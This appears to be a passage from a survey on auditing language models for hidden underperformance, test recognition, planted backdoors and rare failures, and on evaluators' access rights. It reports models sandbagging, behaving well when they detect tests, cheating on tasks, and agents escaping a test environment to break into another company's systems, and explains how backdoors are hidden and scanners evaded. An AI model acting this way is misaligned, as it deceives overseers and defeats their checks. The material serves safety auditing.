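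Fine-tuning on one example can reveal a hidden skill because one example is usually too little to teach a weak model the skill but enough to stop a capable model from hiding it. However, a higher score after training doesn't prove that the model was hiding anything. One harmless model gained 10 points on difficult science questions. Most models reached nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe because the opponent always played the same way and the example contained a sequence of moves that beat it. Oak gained 35 points from training but only 13 from its password, so training must also have taught it something.

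An auditor who wants to know whether a model is dangerous may not need to determine whether it was hiding an ability. If training on one example is enough for the model to carry out a cyberattack, the ability matters either way. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend using such training to remove possible underperformance, even though the training is less reliable for detecting underperformance.

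An auditor could use this method without the weights, through an API that offers fine-tuning. The auditor still needs a correct solution to the same kind of task, which may not exist for open-ended work such as research. Training on one type of task exposed Cedar on most of the others, but this didn't work for Oak.

Adding random noise to the weights was less useful. Researchers also call this fuzzing, although it does not involve generating inputs. After the game, the researchers compared each model's best score with noise against its normal score. The improvement averaged about 9% on tasks where a model was underperforming and 4% where it was not, but it varied so much that many individual cases would have been impossible to classify.

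### Models that recognise a test

A failure may also stay hidden because the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Even a perfect judge would then pass the replies, because they contain no failure. Apollo Research's experiment on o3 showed that remarks about being tested in the model's reasoning can change how often it misbehaves. Claude Mythos Preview's activations also showed signs of test recognition that didn't appear in the text it wrote.

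Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this in six open-weight models. They used 16 pairs of short prompts. One prompt in each pair said that the model was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. If a(x) stands for the activations at the end of prompt x, the direction that separates the two is the average difference

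v = (1/16) · Σ [a(real user) − a(evaluator)]

where the sum runs over the 16 pairs. To score a new prompt, they measured how far its activations pointed along v.

In every model, the best layer scored a real conversation higher than a question from an honesty test more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Another model checked the replies to the honesty questions for signs that the test had been recognized, and found none in at least 93.9% of them.

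These figures suggest that reading the replies misses most test recognition, but they don't prove it. The score may partly reflect differences in style and subject between test questions and real conversations. Choosing the best of many layers also makes the method look better. The scores correlated only weakly (below 0.19) with whether a model mentioned being tested. This could mean that the models often recognised tests without mentioning it, or that the score is a poor measure of recognition.

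Changing the activations provides stronger evidence. When Heidari and colleagues pushed them towards the evaluator side, three of the models they tried became more likely to mention a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), pushing the activations of Llama 3.1 8B along a similar direction changed its results on three different tasks, but pushing them by the same amount in random directions did not. So the effects don't seem to come merely from disturbing the model. Very strong pushes can still disrupt a model, and one in Heidari and colleagues' study began to return empty replies.

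A tester can use this to make a hidden failure visible in the output. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes such an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. After researchers removed the direction linked to recognising tests, the model's misalignment score rose from 0% to 8%. An ordinary judge can detect the misbehaviour once it appears in the replies. The increase shows that the 0% score was not safe to rely on, though the rate in real use may not be 8%, because the altered model may differ from the real one in other ways.

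jeibros reports in *Claude knows when you're testing it* that researchers who read Claude's activations found unspoken signs of test recognition in 16% to 26% of transcripts from safety tests, but in less than 1% of real conversations. When they rewrote the test prompts to look more like messages from real users, the signal became weaker. Testers with only API access can rewrite prompts in the same way, but they can't measure how well it worked because they see only the replies.

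The text alone can sometimes show that a test is unreliable. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model so often said that it recognised a test. If developers trained models not to write such remarks, but the models still recognised tests, evaluators would lose this warning and depend more on activations. Developers can already examine activations. Anthropic, for example, used several tools to interpret them in its own assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

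### Planted failures and natural ones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that researchers trained to hide something, and these may be easier to catch than models that misbehave naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of the model in a way that tools can often detect, while a failure that develops over long training may leave more scattered traces. This effect can be large. Mixing ordinary conversations into the secret-word model's training data removed most of the advantage of reading activations.

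Planted failures can also make text-based tools look more effective than they are. The auditing agent succeeded more than 80% of the time when it used plain-text continuation on models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents, probably because these models readily wrote similar documents. The gains were much smaller on models that had learned from conversations, and largely disappeared when those models also had the stronger training against confessing.

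Natural failures could also be easier to find. Cedar didn't have to work out when or how to underperform, because training had given it a fixed rule. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model without such a rule might have to reason about its plan, and an auditor who can read that reasoning might notice the plan. In a practice game with simpler models, some of the deliberate mistakes were obvious from the transcripts. But a model that underperforms in pursuit of a goal might resist fine-tuning in ways that Cedar could not, for example by performing well during training and badly afterwards.

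In AuditBench, the average success rate across all tools ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending on how the researchers had trained the models, even though the 14 behaviours were the same each time. Nobody knows which kind of training comes closest to producing a natural failure, so the success rates can't be used as estimates for real models.

Muench and colleagues planted memory errors to study what happens after an error occurs. They argued that this depends mainly on the machine and how the program was compiled, not on who put the error there, so they had less reason to worry that planted errors would behave differently from natural ones. With a language model, the training that creates a hidden behaviour also affects how well that behaviour is hidden.

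## Rare triggers and what a search that finds nothing can show

If no test input causes a failure, testers will miss it, even if any judge would recognise it. Testers looking for triggered failures therefore need to know how many inputs to try and how much they can conclude if they find nothing.

### Counting the possible triggers

Suppose someone has trained a coding assistant to insert a security hole whenever three particular tokens appear in a row. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, possible three-token sequences. A tester who tries a million sequences a day would need about 2.7 million years to try them all.

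The tester can save time by putting many sequences into each prompt. A prompt of 10,000 tokens contains almost 10,000 overlapping three-token sequences, so about 100 billion prompts could test every sequence, provided the trigger still works in the middle of a long text. At a million prompts a day, this would take about 270 years, and at $2 per million tokens, it would cost about $2 billion. If the trigger has four tokens, both figures grow by a factor of 100,000.

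The search becomes easy if the model reacts to part of the trigger. If each correct token makes insecure code measurably more likely, the tester can find the tokens one at a time, as a grey-box fuzzer does with "bad!". This takes at most 300,000 queries, or about seven hours at the same speed. If any one of the three tokens is enough to set off the backdoor, trying the whole vocabulary takes less than three hours. *TokenScanner* (2026) found similar behavior in add-ons for image generators, where most fragments of a trigger, and most tokens with similar embeddings, could also set off the backdoor. But language models may behave differently, and a careful attacker could train the model to ignore fragments.

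Good guesses about the trigger also shrink the search. If the trigger consists of three words from a list of 2,000 common ones, testing all 8 billion possibilities would take 22 years. Testing a list of 50,000 company names, dates and slogans would take just over an hour. Attackers have a reason to choose such a trigger if they want the backdoor to act on other people's prompts, for example whenever someone mentions a rival company. An attacker who plans to type the trigger personally can choose a random string, which guessing has almost no chance of finding.

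### Triggers that no feasible search can find

Some backdoors can't feasibly be found by querying the model, however the queries are chosen. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. A dishonest company can keep a secret key that shows how to alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. Without the key, no efficient algorithm that can only query the model will find even one application on which the backdoored model differs from an honest version. Seeing a few altered applications doesn't help anyone without the key produce another.

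The proof assumes, as much of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The theorem covers only efficient algorithms, those whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, so it doesn't rule out that an astronomically long search would succeed. The attacker also has to control the finished model, as the company in the example does. The result therefore applies to deliberate sabotage and gives no reason to think that an accidental trigger would be so well hidden.

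Access to the weights helps only partly. Goldwasser and colleagues show that even a tester with the full description of the model can't feasibly find an input that triggers the same backdoor. The tester might still notice that a backdoor exists, because this method isn't designed to hide it from someone reading the weights. For two simple types of network with one hidden layer, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that even the existence of a backdoor can stay hidden from a tester with the weights.

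Later work covers more kinds of model. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, proved a similar result for any neural network that its developer obfuscates before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can work out how. They extended the method to language models with a further assumption about hiding messages in ordinary text. Their proofs require a very strong form of obfuscation that is still impractical. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, proved that backdoors can be undetectable in standard pre-trained image classifiers without obfuscation, assuming that a certain statistical problem is as hard as researchers believe.

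Attackers who can only tamper with the training data have less power. They typically add examples that pair a trigger with a bad reply, and the model learns the rule that connects them. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that a tester can learn the same rule, but needs the weights and as many labelled examples, with and without the trigger, as the attacker used. If a rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant it this way either. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

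However, testers get the labelled examples from earlier attacks or incidents, not from the weights. Kaneko's result is therefore most useful after someone has found or used the backdoor, and it doesn't help an auditor who has never seen the trigger.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that defenders should also look for ways to neutralise backdoors without finding them. One proposal is to add random noise to each input before the model processes it, which can disrupt the attacker's small changes. This works only if the defender knows roughly how large those changes are.

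### Scanning the weights for triggers

Most known backdoors don't use cryptography, and many leave traces in the weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Trigger in the Haystack, a scanner from Microsoft. The scanner tries to make a model repeat memorised training examples, looks for strings that recur in them, and ranks these strings by their effects on the model's output and internal calculations. The user doesn't need to know the trigger or the bad behaviour in advance.

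The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that always produced the same output, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Backdoors that produce insecure code are harder to detect because the output varies. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models with this kind of backdoor.

The method depends on how readily a model reveals its training examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose backdoor was triggered by a tone of obsession with a fictional world such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it if used as a prompt. Comparing activations between two models did make the text stand out. One hint in 512 texts is a weak signal, but if the tester can recognise it, those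 odds are far better than one in 10¹⁵.

A weight scan can even reveal a trigger without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, scored every token in the vocabulary using only the fine-tuned weights, and the highest-ranked token was part of the trigger. But an attacker who knew which weights the method examined could reduce its success to 0 of 16 without making the backdoor less reliable. More generally, a scanner's success against existing backdoors doesn't show how well it will work against an attacker who has studied it.

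Detecting a backdoor at the moment it acts may be easier than finding the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also reports that simple probes of the activations could detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with a detection score above 0.99, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Some of these probes were trained on general examples that did not contain the trigger. However, researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, and a probe can detect a backdoor only when somebody uses the trigger. A probe can therefore protect users of a model, but it can't show before release that the model has no backdoor.

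All these methods need the weights or activations, or at least a way to make the model write without a prompt. A tester with only API access usually has to guess what the trigger might be.

### What 10,000 clean queries show

If a model fails on a share f of ordinary inputs, the chance that n independent queries produce no failures is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives roughly 3/n. So if 10,000 queries produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. There could still be up to 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. To show with the same confidence that a failure occurs less than once in ten million conversations, the tester would need about 30 million queries with no failures, which would cost $300,000 at a cent each.

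The same calculation applies to Microsoft's scanner, which raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few models, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%.

The bound holds only if the queries are independent. Suppose a tester writes 100 questions and has a language model reword each one 100 times. If failures depend on a question's subject and not its wording, these 10,000 queries provide little more evidence than 100 would, and the bound is closer to 3% than to 0.03%.

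The bound also applies only to the kinds of input the tester sampled. Suppose 1% of the pharmacy assistant's customers ask about medicine for their pets, and the assistant gets all of these questions wrong. If the test contained only questions about people, all 10,000 results could be clean even though the real failure rate is 1%, more than 30 times the bound.

An imperfect judge also weakens the bound. If the judge catches only 80% of failures, the bound rises from 0.03% to about 0.0375%. If it catches none, as with some silent failures, there is no bound. Similarly, Böhme (2018) notes in *Assurance in Software Testing* that any statistical guarantee about software covers only the kinds of error that the oracle can recognise.

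When a failure depends on a trigger, the bound can be correct but irrelevant. If the three-token trigger almost never occurs in ordinary prompts, the failure rate in ordinary use is far below 0.03%, but an attacker who knows the trigger can cause the failure every time. Even for ordinary use, a sample with no failures can't distinguish between very small rates. As *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* notes, random sampling will almost always find nothing whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

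### Estimating what testing has missed

Software testers often have no agreed rule for when to stop. Böhme describes meeting a company whose fuzzer was part of a security certification for medical devices. The certification did not specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much residual risk was acceptable, so individual researchers decided from experience. Böhme uses "residual risk" to mean the probability that the next input will reveal a failure not yet found.

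*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) estimates this probability using methods from ecology. Ecologists can't catch every insect in a rainforest, so they use the ones they catch to estimate how many species they have missed. One survey of about half a hectare took 66 person-years and collected 129,494 insects and other arthropods from 6,144 species. In Böhme's analogy, each test input is an animal and each kind of program behaviour is a species. A species can be a crash at a particular place, a path through the code, or any other distinct result that the tester can recognise.

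The simplest estimate is the Good–Turing estimate:

residual risk ≈ f₁ / n

where n is the number of tests and f₁ is the number of species that appeared exactly once. To see why this works, imagine removing one of the n tests at random. The chance that this test was the only one to reveal its species is f₁/n. The next test is in almost the same position, since it also comes on top of a large number of other tests.

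Suppose an auditor asks the pharmacy assistant 10,000 independently chosen questions and sorts the bad replies into 40 kinds of failure, of which twelve appear once and six appear twice. The chance that the next question will reveal a new kind is about 12/10,000, or 0.12%.

Ecologists also estimate how many species remain undiscovered. If f₂ is the number of species that appeared exactly twice, the estimate is f₁²/(2f₂). In the example, this gives 12²/12 = 12 undiscovered kinds of failure, for a total of 52. A related formula predicts that another 10,000 questions would reveal seven or eight of the missing kinds and lower the residual risk to about 0.044%. The estimated total is much less reliable than the residual risk, because the assistant could have a thousand further kinds of failure, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing, and the 10,000 questions would almost certainly reveal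 none of them.

If the tests have found no failures, Böhme applies the Good–Turing estimate to ordinary behaviour instead. Any failure would be a new species, so the chance of discovering a new species is an upper limit on the chance of discovering a failure. Suppose 10,000 independent queries produce no failures, and the auditor sorts the harmless replies into types, 50 of which appear only once. The estimated limit is then 50/10,000, or 0.5%, which is much weaker than the 0.03% limit that follows directly from finding no failures in 10,000 queries. The estimate is therefore most useful when the tests have found some failures and the auditor wants to know how many others there might be.

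### Objections to extrapolating from tests

An old objection is that nobody can infer how software will behave on untried inputs. Böhme quotes the computer scientist John Rushby, who compared programs with bridges in 1992. A bridge responds smoothly to weight, so engineers can test a few critical points and infer the rest, but a program can behave correctly on one input and fail on the next. Programmers can also easily write a branch that almost no input will reach.

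Böhme replies that the statistical methods don't assume smooth behaviour. They estimate how often something new will appear if the tester keeps sampling the same way, and they make no assumption about how rare any single behaviour is. He adds that typical programs don't resemble the artificial example. This is a good answer for rare failures but not for triggered ones, because a model with a planted backdoor closely resembles that example. The backdoor contributes almost nothing to the residual risk but may be the failure that matters most.

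Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, considers a fuzzer that runs for 300 hours and finds nothing. Spring argues that we can't estimate the number of remaining vulnerabilities the way an ecologist estimates the number of fish in a lake, by catching two samples and counting the fish that appear in both. This is because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability, and because the method requires two independent samples, which fuzzing doesn't provide.

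The first problem is worse for language models. If the pharmacy assistant recommends too much ibuprofen in one reply and too much paracetamol in another, an auditor could count one kind of failure or two. If a second auditor sorts the same bad replies into broader categories and only three kinds of failure appear exactly once, the estimated residual risk falls from 0.12% to 0.03%, although the assistant and its replies are the same. Auditors would have to choose their categories before testing and publish them with the result.

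The second problem is easier to avoid. An auditor can get nearly independent samples by drawing each question at random from a fixed collection and starting a new conversation every time.

Spring also argues that the supply of vulnerabilities is effectively unlimited, because no general method can list all the insecure states of a program. If so, any estimate of the total is misleading. But the Good–Turing estimate doesn't depend on a finite total, since it concerns only the chance that the next test will reveal something new.

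### Why guided search weakens the estimate

A guided fuzzer doesn't sample independently, because its later tests depend on its earlier discoveries. Böhme calls this adaptive bias.

Suppose the auditor sends 20 variations of each question that caused one of the 12 kinds of failure seen only once. Many of these variations will probably cause the same failure again, so perhaps none of the 12 kinds will still have appeared exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate would then fall to zero, even though the auditor has learned more about known failures and hardly looked for unknown ones.

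The bias isn't always this severe. Böhme tested the estimates on six security-critical programs, running the fuzzer AFL for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates were reasonably accurate even though AFL guides its search, and the bias shrank as the number of tests grew. But AFL still makes many random changes and looks for any new behaviour. An attacker who uses gradients to pursue one dangerous reply departs much further from random sampling, so this result doesn't show that estimates based on such a search are accurate.

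Guided search therefore tends to find more failures but supports weaker claims about the ones it missed. If a gradient search tries 256,000 candidates and finds nothing, it would be wrong to use n = 256,000 in the zero-failure formula, because those candidates aren't a sample of ordinary prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search can also find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss others by searching in the wrong place.

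An auditor can split the budget between guided search to find failures and a separate random sample to estimate how common they are. For failures too rare to appear in the random sample, the auditor needs another method.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

One option is importance sampling, which corrects the results of a guided search. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, compares it with estimates from activations.

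Wu and Hilton tested both on small language models with one, two and four layers, using eight kinds of artificial input, such as random Python tokens or English words. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They then chose output tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method roughly 65,000 runs of the model. Random sampling with this budget would usually not produce a given one of these tokens even once.

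They report the average squared error in the logarithm of the probability. The table converts this into a typical factor by which the estimates were too high or too low.

| Method | Typical error, one-layer model | Typical error, four-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| The same guess for every token | 13 times | 14 times |
| Activations, using Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 7 times | 9 times |
| Gradient search that treats each input token separately | 4 times | 7 times |
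| Gradient search that takes combinations of tokens into account | 6 times | 5 times |

The best method was clearly better than guessing, but being off by a factor of four or five is a large error for such simple models. The figures also understate the error to expect in a real audit, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's output with a formula fitted to tokens whose true probabilities they knew, which a real auditor could not do.

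They remain interested in activations because a search fails when the right input is infeasible to find. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that scrambles its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but anyone can easily estimate how often that output occurs, because the function's outputs behave like random numbers. In principle, someone who understands how a model works could therefore estimate the probability of a failure that no search can find. Quadratic Logit Decomposition is far from achieving this. Many more samples improved its estimates only up to a point, and they were still worse than those from searches.

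*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* repeated the comparison in 2026 without fitting the estimates to known answers. For the rarest outputs, the searches often found no examples and so estimated the probability as zero. Quadratic Logit Decomposition avoided zeros but tended to give estimates that were too high. The study's own method breaks a rare event into more likely steps. For example, a one-in-a-billion event could be split into nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. The method starts with typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the rare token, varies them, and repeats. Its estimates were less biased but more scattered. The best-scoring method depended on how heavily the researchers penalised underestimates. An auditor most worried about missing a catastrophe might reasonably prefer the method that overestimates.

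These studies estimate how often a random input leads to a certain token when the model always chooses its most likely token. A chat model can also fail by chance on a prompt that is usually safe. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate this risk in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They change the model's weights so that a chosen failure becomes much more common, sample from the altered model, and use importance sampling to calculate how often the original would fail.

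They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, in models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion weights. In one of the settings where they could best verify the answers, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million, even after counting the computation needed to alter the model. On the smaller model, 95% of the estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, so an estimate of one in 100 million could mean anything from about one in 6 million to one in 1.6 billion. This range is wide, but 10,000 queries in which the event never occurred would only have shown that its rate was below about one in 3,000.

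Testers can't change a model's weights without access to them. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, improve the sampling and leave the model unchanged. They pause at intervals while the model is writing, then spend more of the budget on unfinished replies that seem likely to end in the failure. They identify these replies using the model's internal representations, so an ordinary API customer can't copy the method directly. A tester could replace the internal signal with a judge that reads the unfinished text, but would still need an API that can continue a reply from the middle.

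### Forecasting from a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues forecast failures from the prompts that come closest to causing them. They call the chance that a prompt produces a particular bad reply its elicitation probability. The highest elicitation probability tends to rise in a regular pattern as a developer tests more prompts, and the researchers extrapolate that pattern to larger numbers of prompts.

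Suppose the highest probability is one in a million (10⁻⁶) among 100 prompts and one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) among 1,000. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in prompts, it will be about 2.7 among 10,000 prompts and 1.8 among 100,000. The most dangerous of the 100,000 prompts would succeed about once in 60 attempts, even though a tester who collected one reply to each of the first 1,000 would very probably have seen only refusals. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

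They tried this with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using between 100 and 1,000 prompts to make forecasts for as many as 90,000. In the main experiment, 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value. The figure was 86% when they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error in the main experiment was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very wrong. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model seem safer than it is. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

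Most of these experiments used log-probabilities to measure the chance of one particular harmful sentence or keyword. The researchers also ran a smaller test with ordinary replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, collecting at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%. A tester with API-only access could do the same, but would have to pay for many replies to each prompt. The tester would also need some failures, because if every reply is safe, all the measured probabilities are zero and there is no pattern to extend.

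Jones and colleagues also assume that future prompts will resemble the ones in the test. Their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the test, while a popular model may receive billions. Attackers can also change their prompts in response to the model's replies, which the forecasts don't account for. A backdoor is even harder to forecast, because the model's responses to prompts without the trigger may give no sign of how it will respond to prompts with it.

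## What external auditors can establish at each level of access

Deeper access helps an auditor more with some kinds of failure than with others. Each level of access in the table includes the levels to its left.

| Kind of failure | Text replies only | With log-probabilities, raw reasoning or fine-tuning | With gradients, activations or weights | Out of reach at every level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
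| Frequent | Can find it and measure its rate with a few hundred queries | Needs fewer queries if the failure is a single token | Little further gain | Its rate on kinds of input the auditor didn't sample |
| Rare | Can bound the rate at about 3/n after n clean queries | Can read the probability of a short answer directly | Can estimate some rates without seeing a failure, often only to within a factor of ten | Precise rates for the rarest failures |
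| Triggered | Can find it only by guessing the trigger | Can close in on the trigger if parts of it change the probabilities | Can find many known kinds of backdoor by scanning the weights | Triggers hidden with cryptography |
| Silent | Can find some cases with varied prompts, but can't bound the rate | Can notice some plans in the reasoning, and restore some hidden abilities by fine-tuning | Can detect internal signs, with false alarms | Proof that the model hides nothing |
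| Serving | Can detect large substitutions by comparing replies with trusted ones | Can detect very small changes cheaply | Can generate trusted replies from the declared weights | What the provider serves between checks |

Gray Swan needed only a few runs of each scenario to separate the models that cheated most from those that cheated least, because these failures were frequent. Wu and Hilton's estimates for rare failures were far off even with access to the weights. Microsoft's scanner used the weights to detect most simple backdoors, but no feasible search can find the cryptographic triggers that Goldwasser and colleagues described. In the UK auditing game for silent failures, fine-tuning exposed only one of the two underperforming models, and the activation probe raised false alarms. For serving failures, Gao and colleagues used text alone to find endpoints that differed from Meta's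 weights, and log-probabilities later made such checks far cheaper.

Auditors need an ordinary customer account to detect serving failures, whatever other access they have, because a special interface for auditors may connect them to a different model from the one the public uses.

### How many queries a look inside is worth

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measured how far extra queries can make up for missing access. The researchers trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three kinds of audit. For each kind, they varied how much of the model the probe could read, the number of queries and the size of the probe. Combinations that give equally good results show how many extra queries are needed to replace a given amount of access.

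In the first audit, the probe estimated how differently a classifier treats two groups of people. Increasing the queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for the larger probes. Access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the difference in treatment is calculated from average outputs, and the auditor can already see the outputs.

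The second audit looked for a dishonest developer who answers a query with a plausible-looking response that the classifier gave to a different input. A probe that saw only the classifier's yes-or-no answers had a detection score of 0.50, no better than guessing, however many queries it had. Access to the raw score behind each answer raised the detection score by 0.08 on average, the layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input another 0.05. Unlike Gao and colleagues' test, the probe had no trusted replies from the same model for comparison, so the result shows how much an auditor loses without them.

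The third audit used probes to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. With only the text and log-probabilities of 3,000 replies, the average detection score was at most 0.90. Adding activations from one layer near the output gave 0.92 with 100 replies and 0.98 with 3,000. In this test, access to one layer therefore compensated for having about one-thirtieth of the data. Adding further layers raised the score by 0.01 or less on average, although Mistral's model was an exception.

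The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data, such as a model denying that it knew the answer to a harmful question. Even with all the data and layers, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. More training data often made this worse, perhaps because the probes learned details specific to one kind of lie. Also, the models in the training data lied because a prompt told them to. If a probe like this finds nothing, an auditor has learned little about lies that arise in other ways.

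### What auditors get now

Well-connected evaluators already get more access than ordinary customers. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had API access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. It could also read the raw reasoning, and OpenAI answered written questions about its safety claims (METR, 2026). Earlier in the year, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI.

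This access didn't solve the problem of deciding what counts as a failure. METR wanted to estimate the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement.

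METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. If a later model misbehaved less, it might be safer, or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks outsiders can't tell which by testing a model shortly before release, and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a recent example of what tests of a finished model can miss. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo says such tests could not have caught this, because the incident happened much earlier in development. Goyal and colleagues report that, in the outside investigation that followed, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on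 seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

Some developers have since begun to let evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team's six members have company hardware and office space and can use nearly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

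OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the resulting pilot as much more restrictive. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, under which the four participating organisations can get access to source code, training data, monitoring systems, staff and versions of a model from different stages of training, depending on the evaluation.

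- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including cases that OpenAI's own monitors may have missed.
- Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will analyse the internals of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
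- Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

Goodfire's involvement is a recent change. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that external evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on a closed model.

A dispute about Apollo's part began within three weeks. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the narrower scope could prevent Apollo from determining whether the models can act against users. Outsiders know about the dispute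 partly because Apollo had negotiated the right to describe the limits of its work. Auditors should secure this right before starting.

Government institutes also depend on developers' cooperation. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), several versions of their safety filters, the filters' scores, and details of their design. But Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK institute in September 2026.

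The US government has more leverage. Fortune (2026) reports that in June the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by placing export controls on them, then worked with the company on security before their release. The public learns little about such reviews. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies will see the details of the voluntary framework for evaluating models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal story reporting that officials have also told CAISI to pause its public reports.

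### Legal rights to access

The European Commission has had much stronger powers since August 2026. *Article 92* of the AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate risks that could affect the EU as a whole, or to check whether the provider complies with the Act when the information the office has requested isn't enough to show this. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a provider that refuses.

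*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask for the weights, which Article 92 doesn't mention, as well as access to the servers that host the model and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a conversation. A request can extend to everything the provider's employees can use, as long as the access suits the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging, which would help keep the test questions secret.

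Only the Commission and the experts it appoints have these powers, so an auditor acting on its own can't invoke Article 92. The regulation's rules on independence may also count against some of the most experienced evaluators. When it appoints an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo would both have such agreements to declare.

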